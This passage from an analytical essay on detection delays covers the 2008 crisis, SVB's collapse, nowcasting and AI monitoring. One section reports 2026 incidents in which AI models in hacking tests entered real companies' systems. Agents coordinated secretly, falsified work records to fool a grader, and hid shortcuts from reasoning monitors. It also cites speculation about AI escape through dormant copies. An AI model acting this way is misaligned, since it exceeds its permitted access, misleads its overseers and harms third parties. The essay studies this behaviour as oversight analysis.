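But lenders did not treat all borrowers alike. Acharya and colleagues' results imply that a typical conduit with the most common guarantee lost about 19% of its funding after 9 August, while those with the two weakest kinds lost about 60%. Conduits that held receivables, such as customers' unpaid bills, also kept more of their funding. So lenders could tell strong guarantees from weak ones and had some idea which assets to avoid. Gorton's account better explains why they could not judge the banks behind the guarantees.

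### Why early warnings did not settle the matter

Several people saw part of the problem early. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned central bankers that banks might still hold the risks they appeared to have sold, and that they could stop lending to each other in a crisis. The same year, the investor Michael Burry began buying credit default swaps on subprime securities. He had to keep paying for them while his clients tried to withdraw their money.

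An official who listened to every warning would not have known which one to act on. Rajan described a weakness but could not say how large the losses would be, which firms would bear them or when. Burry had studied the mortgages, but anyone who disagreed with him could point out that house prices had not fallen nationwide in decades. Other economists expected a different crisis, in which foreigners stopped lending to the United States and the dollar collapsed.

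Capital ratios, the usual measure of bank safety, were also reassuring. The IMF's autumn 2007 report said the most important institutions had entered the turmoil with adequate capital, according to Investment Executive. Banks had to hold little or no capital against conduits, so their capital ratios gave little sign of these risks.

### What was still undecided in mid-2007

By the summer of 2007 lenders had already made the subprime mortgages, and many borrowers could keep up with their payments only if rising house prices let them refinance. Much of the subprime loss was therefore hard to avoid. In April 2008 the IMF said banks had reported more than $200 billion of subprime losses and might report another $80 billion.

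Banks could have raised capital while investors were still willing to provide it. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, told the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, that raising equity had "a perception issue", because it could make the firm look weak. In January 2008, Lehman increased its dividend instead.

Lehman failed on 15 September. A large money market fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full, and people rushed to withdraw from similar funds until the government guaranteed them. Three weeks after the failure, the IMF estimated losses on American assets at $1.4 trillion, according to *IMF estimates crisis losses at $1.4 trillion*. Dattels and Kodres (2009) reported in *Further Action Needed to Reinforce Signs of Market Recovery* that the estimate had almost doubled by the following April. Lehman's failure was not the only cause of that increase. The United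 States had been in recession since December 2007, and house prices were still falling.

Officials said they could not legally rescue Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball has examined Lehman's finances and disagrees. If he is right, the worst phase of the crisis could still have been avoided the weekend before Lehman went bankrupt, although a loan would not have removed its losses on property.

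Governments then put capital into banks, guaranteed their debts and, in the United States, published a stress test. By September 2009 the estimate of worldwide losses had fallen by about $600 billion, largely because securities had recovered some of their value, according to the IMF's *Transcript of the Global Financial Stability Report Press Conference with Jose Viñals* (2009). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had bought many of the securities that AIG had insured, for less than half their face value. It eventually made about $6.6 billion on them, so panic had pushed their prices too low, but owners who held on would still have lost much of what they originally paid.

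## Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, two weeks after publishing its annual report. Unlike Lehman, it had disclosed its main weakness on its balance sheet.

### A $15 billion loss in brackets

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as investors put large sums into start-ups, which deposited the money at the bank. SVB put much of it into government-backed mortgage bonds, which carried little risk of default but paid a low fixed rate for years. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 0.08% to 4.57% between March 2022 and March 2023, and the bonds lost value, much as the thrifts' mortgages had.

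The figures below come from SVB's annual report, Zacks, and the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure.

| SVB's parent group, 31 December 2022 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Total assets | 212 |
| Bonds held to maturity, at cost | 91 |
| The same bonds, at market value | 76 |
| Bonds available for sale, at market value | 26 |
| Loans | 74 |
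| Deposits | 173 |
| Equity | 16 |

About 94% of the deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the limit of $250,000 per depositor. The average for other large banks was 41%.

A bank can class a bond as held to maturity if it intends to keep the bond until the borrower repays it, and is able to. It then records the bond at roughly what it paid, as the thrifts did with their mortgages. The reasoning is that a bank that waits will be repaid in full. SVB's balance sheet gave the market value of these bonds in brackets, on the same line as their cost. The market value was $15 billion lower. This loss was almost as large as the bank's equity but was not deducted from it. SVB Financial Group (2022) had reported a slightly larger loss in its accounts for September.

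A bank that sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds generally has to mark down all the rest. SVB could therefore keep the loss out of its equity only as long as it didn't need to sell any.

Banks report bonds classed as available for sale at market value, but a bank of SVB's size could leave losses on these bonds out of its regulatory capital too. SVB's main capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average for large banks.

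### From announcement to closure

By early 2023 SVB's customers were spending their cash faster than they could raise more, and two rating agencies were considering downgrading the bank. SVB sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale bonds, announced the sale on 8 March, and closed less than 48 hours later.

| California time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, afternoon | After the stock market closes, SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on the sale and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, says the same day that it will wind down. |
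| Thursday 9 March, morning | Depositors begin to withdraw. At about 11:30 SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asks venture capital investors to stay calm. |
| Thursday, close of business | Withdrawals reach $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. SVB has overdrawn its cash by nearly $1 billion. |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | SVB tells supervisors that it expects customers to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday. |
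| Friday 10 March, morning | California's bank regulator closes SVB, and the FDIC takes it over. |

Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. SVB lost deposits about 35 times as fast.

SVB's announcement on 8 March contained news, but the much larger loss on the bonds it had not sold was already public. The announcement made SVB's trouble common knowledge, so each depositor had reason to expect others to withdraw their money.

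SVB was also badly prepared to borrow. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against their bonds, but SVB had not tested borrowing this way in 2022 and did not have the necessary collateral in place. The Federal Reserve concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but could have made its failure more orderly.

### A few large depositors

*Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC, 2026), a staff study, examines account records and wire transfers at SVB and two other banks that failed in spring 2023. Banking Dive reports that the largest 0.5% of SVB's depositors, with at least $49 million each, held 39% of its deposits, and that 74% of these depositors joined the run. If those who ran had typical balances for the group and withdrew nearly everything, they removed about 29% of SVB's deposits, more than the bank lost on 9 March. Customers whose money was fully insured generally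 stayed.

Many of the large depositors also knew one another. Venture capital firms had funded the companies that banked at SVB, and some of these firms advised the companies to withdraw their money.

Social media and online banking are popular explanations for the speed of the run. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) summarises the research on both. Cookson and colleagues found that share prices fell further in March 2023 at banks with more exposure to Twitter. Benmelech, Yang and Zator found that banks with fewer branches and more spending on technology lost more deposits. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026), a study of 160,000 tweets, found that comments about SVB had turned unusually negative before the run. None of these results shows how much slower the run would have been without Twitter or banking apps.

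About 87% of the money that left SVB went by wire transfer, according to PCBB's *What the FDIC’s New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026), a newsletter for bankers. The economist Jonathan Rose has pointed out that wires were already important in the run on Continental Illinois in 1984. A company with $50 million at risk could have wired it out decades ago, so I would put more weight on the concentration of deposits than on the technology.

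SVB lost $89.9 billion of deposits in all, so about half must have left after 9 March. According to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, withdrawals continued even after the government guaranteed every deposit on 12 March, perhaps because customers did not know what would happen to the bank.

### Hundreds of banks had similar losses

*Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that rising interest rates had left American banks' assets worth $2.2 trillion less than the banks' books showed. The loss was nearly as large as all the capital in the banking system. The researchers used the maturities that each bank reported to regulators and applied the fall in market prices of similar bonds and mortgages. Other researchers put the loss lower, at $1.1 trillion to $1.75 trillion, mostly because they assumed different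 repayment times for borrowers.

About 500 banks, roughly a tenth of the total, had proportionally larger losses than SVB, and a tenth had less capital. But uninsured deposits funded 78% of SVB's assets, and only 1% of banks relied on them more heavily. If losses and uninsured funding were unrelated, only about five banks would have been worse than SVB on both. SVB therefore looks easy to pick out, but it is easier to choose the right two measures after a bank has failed.

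Cipriani and colleagues looked for runs that other banks had survived. They used confidential records of transfers between 663 banks to compare each bank's daily net payments with its average over the previous year. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow was more than five standard deviations above this average, which had happened on fewer than 0.2% of days, and excluded banks that had ever had such a day before.

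Twenty-two banks suffered runs between 9 and 14 March, but only SVB and Signature Bank failed in that period. On Friday 10 March, most of the withdrawals came after the FDIC announced that SVB had closed. Nineteen banks had a run on Monday 13 March, the day after the government guaranteed deposits at SVB and Signature. The value of payments leaving these banks roughly quadrupled while the number of payments rose by only about a fifth, so large depositors were running from these banks too.

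Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not have one. Banks with publicly traded shares were more vulnerable, probably because all depositors can see a share price fall. Even so, only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% had a run.

The surviving banks replaced the lost deposits by borrowing rather than selling their bonds. Selling would have turned hidden losses into reported ones. By the end of June, paying higher interest had typically brought their deposits back. Only a few of the banks that Jiang and colleagues considered at risk had failed by early 2024. This does not prove that the others were safe, because the government had offered banks loans against the full face value of their bonds.

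### Was SVB insolvent?

Subtracting the $15 billion loss from SVB's $16 billion of equity leaves about $1 billion. Seru, one of the economists who worked with Jiang, reaches a lower figure by including the fall in the value of loans. When interest rates rise, an asset loses roughly its value times its duration (the average wait for its payments, in years) times the rise in rates. For a simplified SVB with $200 billion of assets:

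**$200 billion × 3.8 years × 3% ≈ $23 billion**

A small gain on the deposits reduces the net loss to $21 billion. With equity of $15 billion, the bank is $6 billion short.

Neither calculation gives SVB much credit for cheap deposits. A bank that pays its depositors less than the market rate makes money on them for as long as they stay. Suppose SVB's depositors accepted one percentage point less than the market rate and would stay for five years. Every $100 of deposits would then be worth about $5 to the bank, so $185 billion of deposits would be worth $9.3 billion. Adding this to Seru's shortfall gives:

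| Share of deposits that leaves | Value of the remaining deposits to the bank ($ billion) | Bank's net worth ($ billion) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| 75% | 2.3 | −3.7 |

This bank is solvent if all its depositors stay, but insolvent if more than about 35% of deposits leave. Jiang and colleagues call such a failure a self-fulfilling solvency run. Unlike the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, this one can fail even if it sells its investments at full market value, because its solvency depends partly on depositors staying.

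The dispute is over how much cheap deposits are worth. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl argued in 2021 that these deposits become more valuable as interest rates rise, which protects banks against losses on long-term bonds. Jiang and colleagues reply that this protection disappears in a run, when the bank most needs it.

Five years was probably too generous an assumption for SVB. The Financial Times' *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (2023) reported that its deposits had fallen in every quarter of 2022. In April 2022, SVB was in breach of its own limit on interest rate risk, and it eliminated the breach by changing its model to use more optimistic assumptions about how long depositors would stay. Over the same period, it also removed some of its protection against rising rates.

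The FDIC's losses also suggest insolvency. The FDIC estimates that uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature would have lost $16.7 billion without the guarantee (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Failures*, 2026). This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of that amount may be the cost of closing and selling the banks.

SVB could probably have stayed open for some time, as insolvent thrifts did, if its depositors had kept their money there. But long-term interest rates rose further that year, so its bonds would have lost more value before they recovered.

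### Who had noticed

Investors had been increasing their bets against SVB's shares since April 2022. One of them, William Martin, described the bond losses on Twitter on 18 January 2023. The Financial Times article appeared on 22 February, and the next day the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart told readers that SVB had been technically insolvent at market prices in the previous quarter. Yet on 1 March, only one of 24 professional analysts rated the shares a "sell", while 12 rated them a "buy" and 11 a "hold".

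SVB's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had been recording problems for years. The Federal Reserve lists 31 formal findings that were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The most relevant steps were:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, SVB's ability to meet withdrawals |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
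| August 2022 | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest rate risk |

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they only gave advice until November 2022. Although the losses were in SVB's accounts, supervisors did not recognise interest rate risk as material until late 2022.

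Supervisors had recognised SVB's liquidity problem well before the bank failed. But they had rated SVB satisfactory only a few months before the findings of November 2021, and some questioned whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. These failures broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action, but supervisors accepted that the shortfall was "operational". They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

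Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners spread their attention too widely, and that tougher supervision alone would not solve this. The findings give that argument some support, since by my count 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data, and only one concerned interest rates.

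Visible action by officials could also have started a run, because so many of SVB's depositors were uninsured. Becker sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB. Senior officials considered removing him but decided against it, partly to avoid signalling SVB's decline to the market, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

That risk was much smaller in November 2021. SVB's share price peaked 13 days after supervisors issued the liquidity findings, so the bank could have raised capital on far better terms then than in March 2023, when its attempt to raise $2.25 billion set off the run.

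## Passive, measurement and adversarial delay

Whether better monitoring shortens a delay depends on what causes the delay. Lehman used Repo 105 to hide part of its debt, so regulators could not have worked out the true total from its accounts, and more honest accounts would have helped. SVB's accounts already showed a $15 billion loss, and its supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems but still acted too late.

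### Where the delay comes from

Passive delay comes from the process itself. A virus takes days to cause symptoms, and the deep ocean takes centuries to warm.

Measurement delay comes from the instrument or the rules for using it. A health service may test only people who have travelled, or an accounting standard may let a bank record bonds at what it paid for them.

Adversarial delay happens when somebody hides the state that others are trying to detect. People can also delay acting when they already know enough to respond.

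| Source of delay | Example | Length |
|---|---|---:|
| Passive | From catching COVID-19 to first symptoms | 5 days (median) |
| Passive | From catching HIV to developing AIDS | about 10 years (median) |
| Measurement | From a confirmed COVID-19 case to its entry in Britain's health database, early in 2020 | up to 3 weeks |
| Measurement | From NASA's ozone readings of October 1983 to correct South Pole data that could confirm them | 12 months |
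| Adversarial | From the rise in CFC-11 emissions to its publication | 5 to 6 years |
| Acting | From a thrift's insolvency on its books to its closure or rescue | 38 months (average) |
| Acting | Supervisors' work on an agreement to make SVB fix its problems | over 7 months |

Most of the cases mix several kinds of delay. The CFC-11 producers hid what they were doing, but the extra gas would have taken years to stand out in atmospheric measurements anyway. A better instrument can sometimes bypass a passive delay, as the HIV blood test did by detecting infection years before AIDS appeared.

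The kind of delay also depends on who is observing. A Japanese bank that lent a builder the money to pay its own interest almost certainly knew the loan was bad, but its regulator faced an adversarial delay. American officials in 1982 knew that the thrifts had lost far more than their books showed, so the officials' delay was mostly in acting. A saver who trusted the books faced a measurement delay.

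### How each delay responds to effort

Health agencies can't shorten an incubation period, but they can correct for it if they know how long it is. If infections double every three days and appear in the figures nine days late, multiplying the reported number by eight gives a fair estimate of current infections. The correction fails if the estimated lag is wrong, as the CDC's early estimate for HIV was.

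Improving the instrument shortens a measurement delay only if it fixes the part that is failing. In February 2020, for example, more laboratory capacity would have done little to improve the American COVID-19 figures while the travel rule for tests stayed in place.

An adversarial delay can return after better monitoring reduces it. Suppose a firm moves debt off its books for one week at the end of each quarter, when it has to publish its accounts, so the debt is hidden for four weeks a year. If the regulator starts checking on one random date a year, it has a 92% chance of choosing a week when the debt is visible. The firm can respond by hiding the debt all year, at 13 times the cost. The random check works if the firm decides this is too expensive. Otherwise, the regulator is no better off than before, and the old figures for how often checks succeed are now misleading.

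The best detector is therefore one that the person hiding something cannot influence, like the air measurements that exposed the CFC-11 producers.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. In an accidental loss of control, for example, many automated systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, and disconnecting them from each other would stop the problem. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to contain it and adapts to what they do. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Adversarial cases would need a planned series of increasingly strong measures.

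Circuit breakers also address delay in acting on a known problem, which better detection does little to shorten. SVB's supervisors already had 31 open findings, and another would probably not have made them act faster. A rule requiring a response when the bank failed its own stress test might have sped them up.

### What silence proves

When a detector raises no alarm, the chance of a hidden problem falls. How far it falls depends on how many real problems the detector would have caught.

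Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 firms, 100 of which have a hidden problem. Before the check, each firm has a 10% chance of having the problem. For simplicity, suppose the inspector never raises a false alarm.

| | Detector catches 80% of problems | Concealment cuts this to 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firms with a problem and no alarm | 20 | 80 |
| Firms with no problem and no alarm | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that a firm with no alarm has a problem | 2.2% | 8.2% |

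If *p* is the chance of a problem before the check and *d* is the share of problems that the detector catches, the general formula is:

**chance of a problem after silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

If a good detector raises no alarm, the risk that a firm is unsound falls by more than three-quarters. If unsound firms conceal their problems effectively, it falls by less than a fifth, although the inspector sees the same thing in both cases. False alarms make little difference. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of sound firms, the remaining risk would be 2.3% with a good detector and 8.6% with effective concealment.

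An inspector often won't know whether anyone is hiding a problem. Suppose half of the 100 firms with a problem conceal it. The detector then misses 40 of the 50 concealed problems and 10 of the other 50, so a firm with no alarm has a 5.3% chance of having a problem. Concealed problems make up four-fifths of those missed, compared with half of all problems.

Repeating a check helps if the checks fail independently. After three clean results from the good detector, the risk is below 0.1%. After three from the detector that catches 20%, it is 5.4%. If the same trick defeats the weaker detector every time, the second and third checks add nothing and the risk stays at 8.2%. An inspector who suspects concealment should therefore use a different kind of check instead of repeating the first one.

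### When people found the 2026 AI incidents

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Most of these tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

| Company | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
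| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Before 5 August; Meta was still investigating | By 5 August | 5 August |

In July, Anthropic gave a date for only the earliest of its first three incidents. Meta's disclosure date comes from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

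The table is incomplete. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The model was meant to have internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed incidents from outside testing. By 5 August there had been so many incidents that the blogger Willison (2026) created an "accidental-cyberattacks" tag to track them.

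Anthropic's delay was mostly measurement delay. The evidence was in its own logs, but nobody had searched them for such incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and by the next day had found all three cases among 141,006 test runs. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either.

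Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. The AI agents it used to choose which records to examine missed a set of test runs that had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, about seven months old. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

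Google's case combines a measurement delay with a decision not to publish. The testing firm Irregular ran the test in May and says it told the AI companies concerned in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google made sure that the three hacked companies knew. According to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google's view is that the incidents caused no damage and were not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

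Many of these cases share a cause, so they are not independent evidence of how models behave. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that began on 30 July to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. Either way, a mistake in one firm's tests affected several companies at once, and none of them noticed for months.

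### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI found its incident much sooner, about a week after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. But it had been receiving warnings since May. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board, and notices instances of forbidden internet access. |
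| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call team advises that the evaluation can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and fix the weaknesses they know about. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
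| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and link its models to the attack. |

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files that its own agents had stored.

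Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and both descriptions are fair. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew the central fact, that agents in an evaluation were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody intended. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board even in early July. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and kept it stopped until it understood the problem, it would probably have prevented the attack two weeks later. This would have been more useful than a more sensitive alarm, since the existing alarm had worked.

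### Whether the models hid what they did

In its September assessment, Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions in any of the four incidents, though it had examined only the first three in depth. This finding supports the view that Anthropic's delay came from measurement, because the models left a full record and nobody read it.

The record was still misleading in one important case. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed each piece of that evidence separately to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

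The model might have been deceiving its overseers, or it might have been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic favours the second explanation and found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But some results are harder to explain as an innocent mistake. When researchers asked the model whether it might be causing real harm, it said yes in 13% of cases, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic cautions that such answers change with the wording of the question.

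A model can mislead a monitor without intending to. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The kind that reads a model's reasoning after the event caught all of them except the Mythos 5 case, where the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

Anthropic's own researchers had made a similar mistake. In July they said the models had attacked real systems because the models believed those systems were part of the exercise. By September they had decided that they had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

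There is clearer evidence of deliberate concealment by AI agents at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. METR found that agents had succeeded in altering about 7% of the records it evaluated, and that all the alterations were small.

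The agents were trying to fool an automated grader. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they believed the grader would read their records to check for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents were adapting to a detector that did not exist. The firm in the earlier example might similarly start hiding its debts all year because of a rumour about random inspections.

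OpenAI also reports that models tried to erase or falsify their records. But it says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign of models trying to deceive human reviewers. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% unless the two are describing different records or different attempts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check it. METR's 7% is approximate, because it relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse the records. METR also examined only agents that had joined the message board, so the figure is not a rate for OpenAI's models in general.

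In both accounts, the models stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, which makes concealment much easier to detect. This advantage may not last if developers train models in ways that punish such openness.

Google reported an accidental test of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% fall did not mean the model took fewer shortcuts, though it would have looked that way to anyone who counted only those in its written reasoning.

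This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, and the model avoided the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Penalising the signal that a monitor relies on makes it less reliable, as it would with a human adversary. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A detection rate measured before such training may be badly wrong afterwards, though we can't tell from one accidental run how large the effect would be elsewhere.

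In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How much adversarial delay is demonstrated

There is good evidence that models sometimes try to falsify records of their work and that training can make their visible reasoning less informative. There is much less evidence that concealment has delayed the discovery of a serious incident. Anthropic found its first three cases within about a day of looking. OpenAI's longest avoidable delay came after staff had traced the activity and decided to let it continue. A faulty test setup and a decision not to publish account for most of the delay in Google's case.

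The table would not include an incident that a model had successfully hidden, which weakens this evidence. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Because the models had not tried to hide any of the four, the result is very weak evidence of how well the search would find an incident that a model had tried to hide. To measure that, researchers would have to create deliberately concealed incidents and see how many the search caught.

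The clean search therefore lowers the probability of further unconcealed incidents much more than that of concealed ones. This is no reason to assume that concealed incidents exist. In the silence example, the chance of a problem was only 8% after a weak detector found nothing, because it was only 10% beforehand. Someone who started with a much lower estimate should still have a low one.

The more alarming claims about adversarial delay are forecasts. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI system might survive containment by leaving dormant copies of itself on other devices and restarting when people became less vigilant. Nothing like this happened in the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI investigated in depth. Anthropic's models each worked alone on the task they had been given, while OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale to pass a test.

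Although the framework leaves out detection, Gruetzemacher comments that a catastrophic loss of control might often be easier to detect than a minor one, but that some kinds could happen faster than people can make decisions. An early alarm might therefore not leave enough time to respond.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about a delay that requires no concealment. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell's argument that a less visible transition comes before people lose control of AI. It happens when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep it. Russell says most of the people he talks to think this has already happened.

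This is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return and has the same problem, which is that nobody can look up either length of time. The second also depends on how much effort people put into the work. Russell's contacts may be right, but their view is a forecast about two uncertain dates, and it would not become a measurement even if the models were completely honest.

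## Estimating the hidden present: nowcasting and stress tests

Epidemiologists and bank regulators often have to act before complete data arrive. Epidemiologists use nowcasting to estimate the current value of a quantity when its data are late or incomplete. Bank regulators use stress tests to calculate whether a bank would survive a specified bad scenario.

### Correcting for late reports

The newest case counts are usually too low because some reports are still on their way. Suppose a health agency knows from experience that it receives 40% of reports in the week people fall ill, 70% by the end of the next week, 90% a week later and all of them a week after that. It can divide each week's count by the share that should have arrived:

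| Week people fell ill | Cases reported so far | Share that should have arrived | Estimated final count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three weeks ago | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Two weeks ago | 225 | 90% | 250 |
| Last week | 210 | 70% | 300 |
| This week | 144 | 40% | 360 |

The reported figures have fallen by more than a third in two weeks, but cases are actually rising by 20% a week.

Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed software for this in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, adapting a method that insurers use for claims. The software estimates the delays from past reports. It also repeats the calculation for earlier weeks, whose final counts are now known, to measure how large its errors tend to be.

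The basic method assumes that delays stay the same. If this week's share dropped to 30%, the agency would have only 108 reports. Dividing by 40% would give 270 cases, and the epidemic would seem to be shrinking.

No correction for delay can recover cases that nobody ever reports. Xiang and Zhu (2026) found in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* that, at the end of each week, the international database held only 7.6% of the bird flu outbreaks that countries would eventually report for that week, or about one in 13. Researchers can estimate the rest from past delays. But when Xiang and Zhu simulated an epidemic and deleted a quarter of the outbreaks before anyone could report them, the data contained no trace of the deleted outbreaks.

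### Back-calculation from AIDS cases

HIV takes so long to cause AIDS that epidemiologists had to estimate infections from many years earlier. In the 1980s Ron Brookmeyer and colleagues proposed back-calculation, which infers past infections from AIDS diagnoses. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020) give the equation in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*:

**A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ I(s) f(t − s) ds**

A(t) is the rate of new AIDS cases at time t, I(s) is the rate of new infections at an earlier time s, and f(t − s) is the probability density for AIDS developing a time t − s after infection. Because this delay varies, each year's AIDS cases come from infections in many earlier years. If epidemiologists know A and f, they can work out I.

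Suppose that nobody develops AIDS in the year of infection, 2% do so one year later, 4% two years later and 6% three years later. Doctors diagnose 20 people in year 2, 80 in year 3 and 220 in year 4.

- **Infections in year 1.** The 20 diagnoses in year 2 are 2% of them, so there were 1,000.
- **Infections in year 2.** The first 1,000 infections explain 40 of the 80 diagnoses in year 3. The other 40 imply 2,000 infections.
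- **Infections in year 3.** Earlier infections explain 140 of the 220 diagnoses in year 4. The other 80 imply 4,000 infections.

The 320 diagnoses reveal 7,000 infections, but they reveal nothing about infections in year 4, because none of those people has AIDS yet.

The answer is also very sensitive to errors. With 240 diagnoses in year 4 instead of 220, the estimate for year 3 rises from 4,000 to 5,000. If 1% of infected people develop AIDS after one year instead of 2%, the original diagnoses imply 2,000 infections in year 1, none in year 2 and 10,000 in year 3. Statisticians limit these swings by assuming that infections follow a fairly smooth curve.

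In the 1990s, new drugs lengthened the time from infection to AIDS, so the old incubation figures no longer applied. Later versions of the method also used HIV test results and counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys, which roughly indicate how long ago a person caught the virus.

### Travellers and sewage

By 16 January 2020 Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus, and Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers. The next day Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), at Imperial College London, published *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*. They used a simple formula:

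**cases in Wuhan = cases found abroad ÷ chance that any one case is found abroad**

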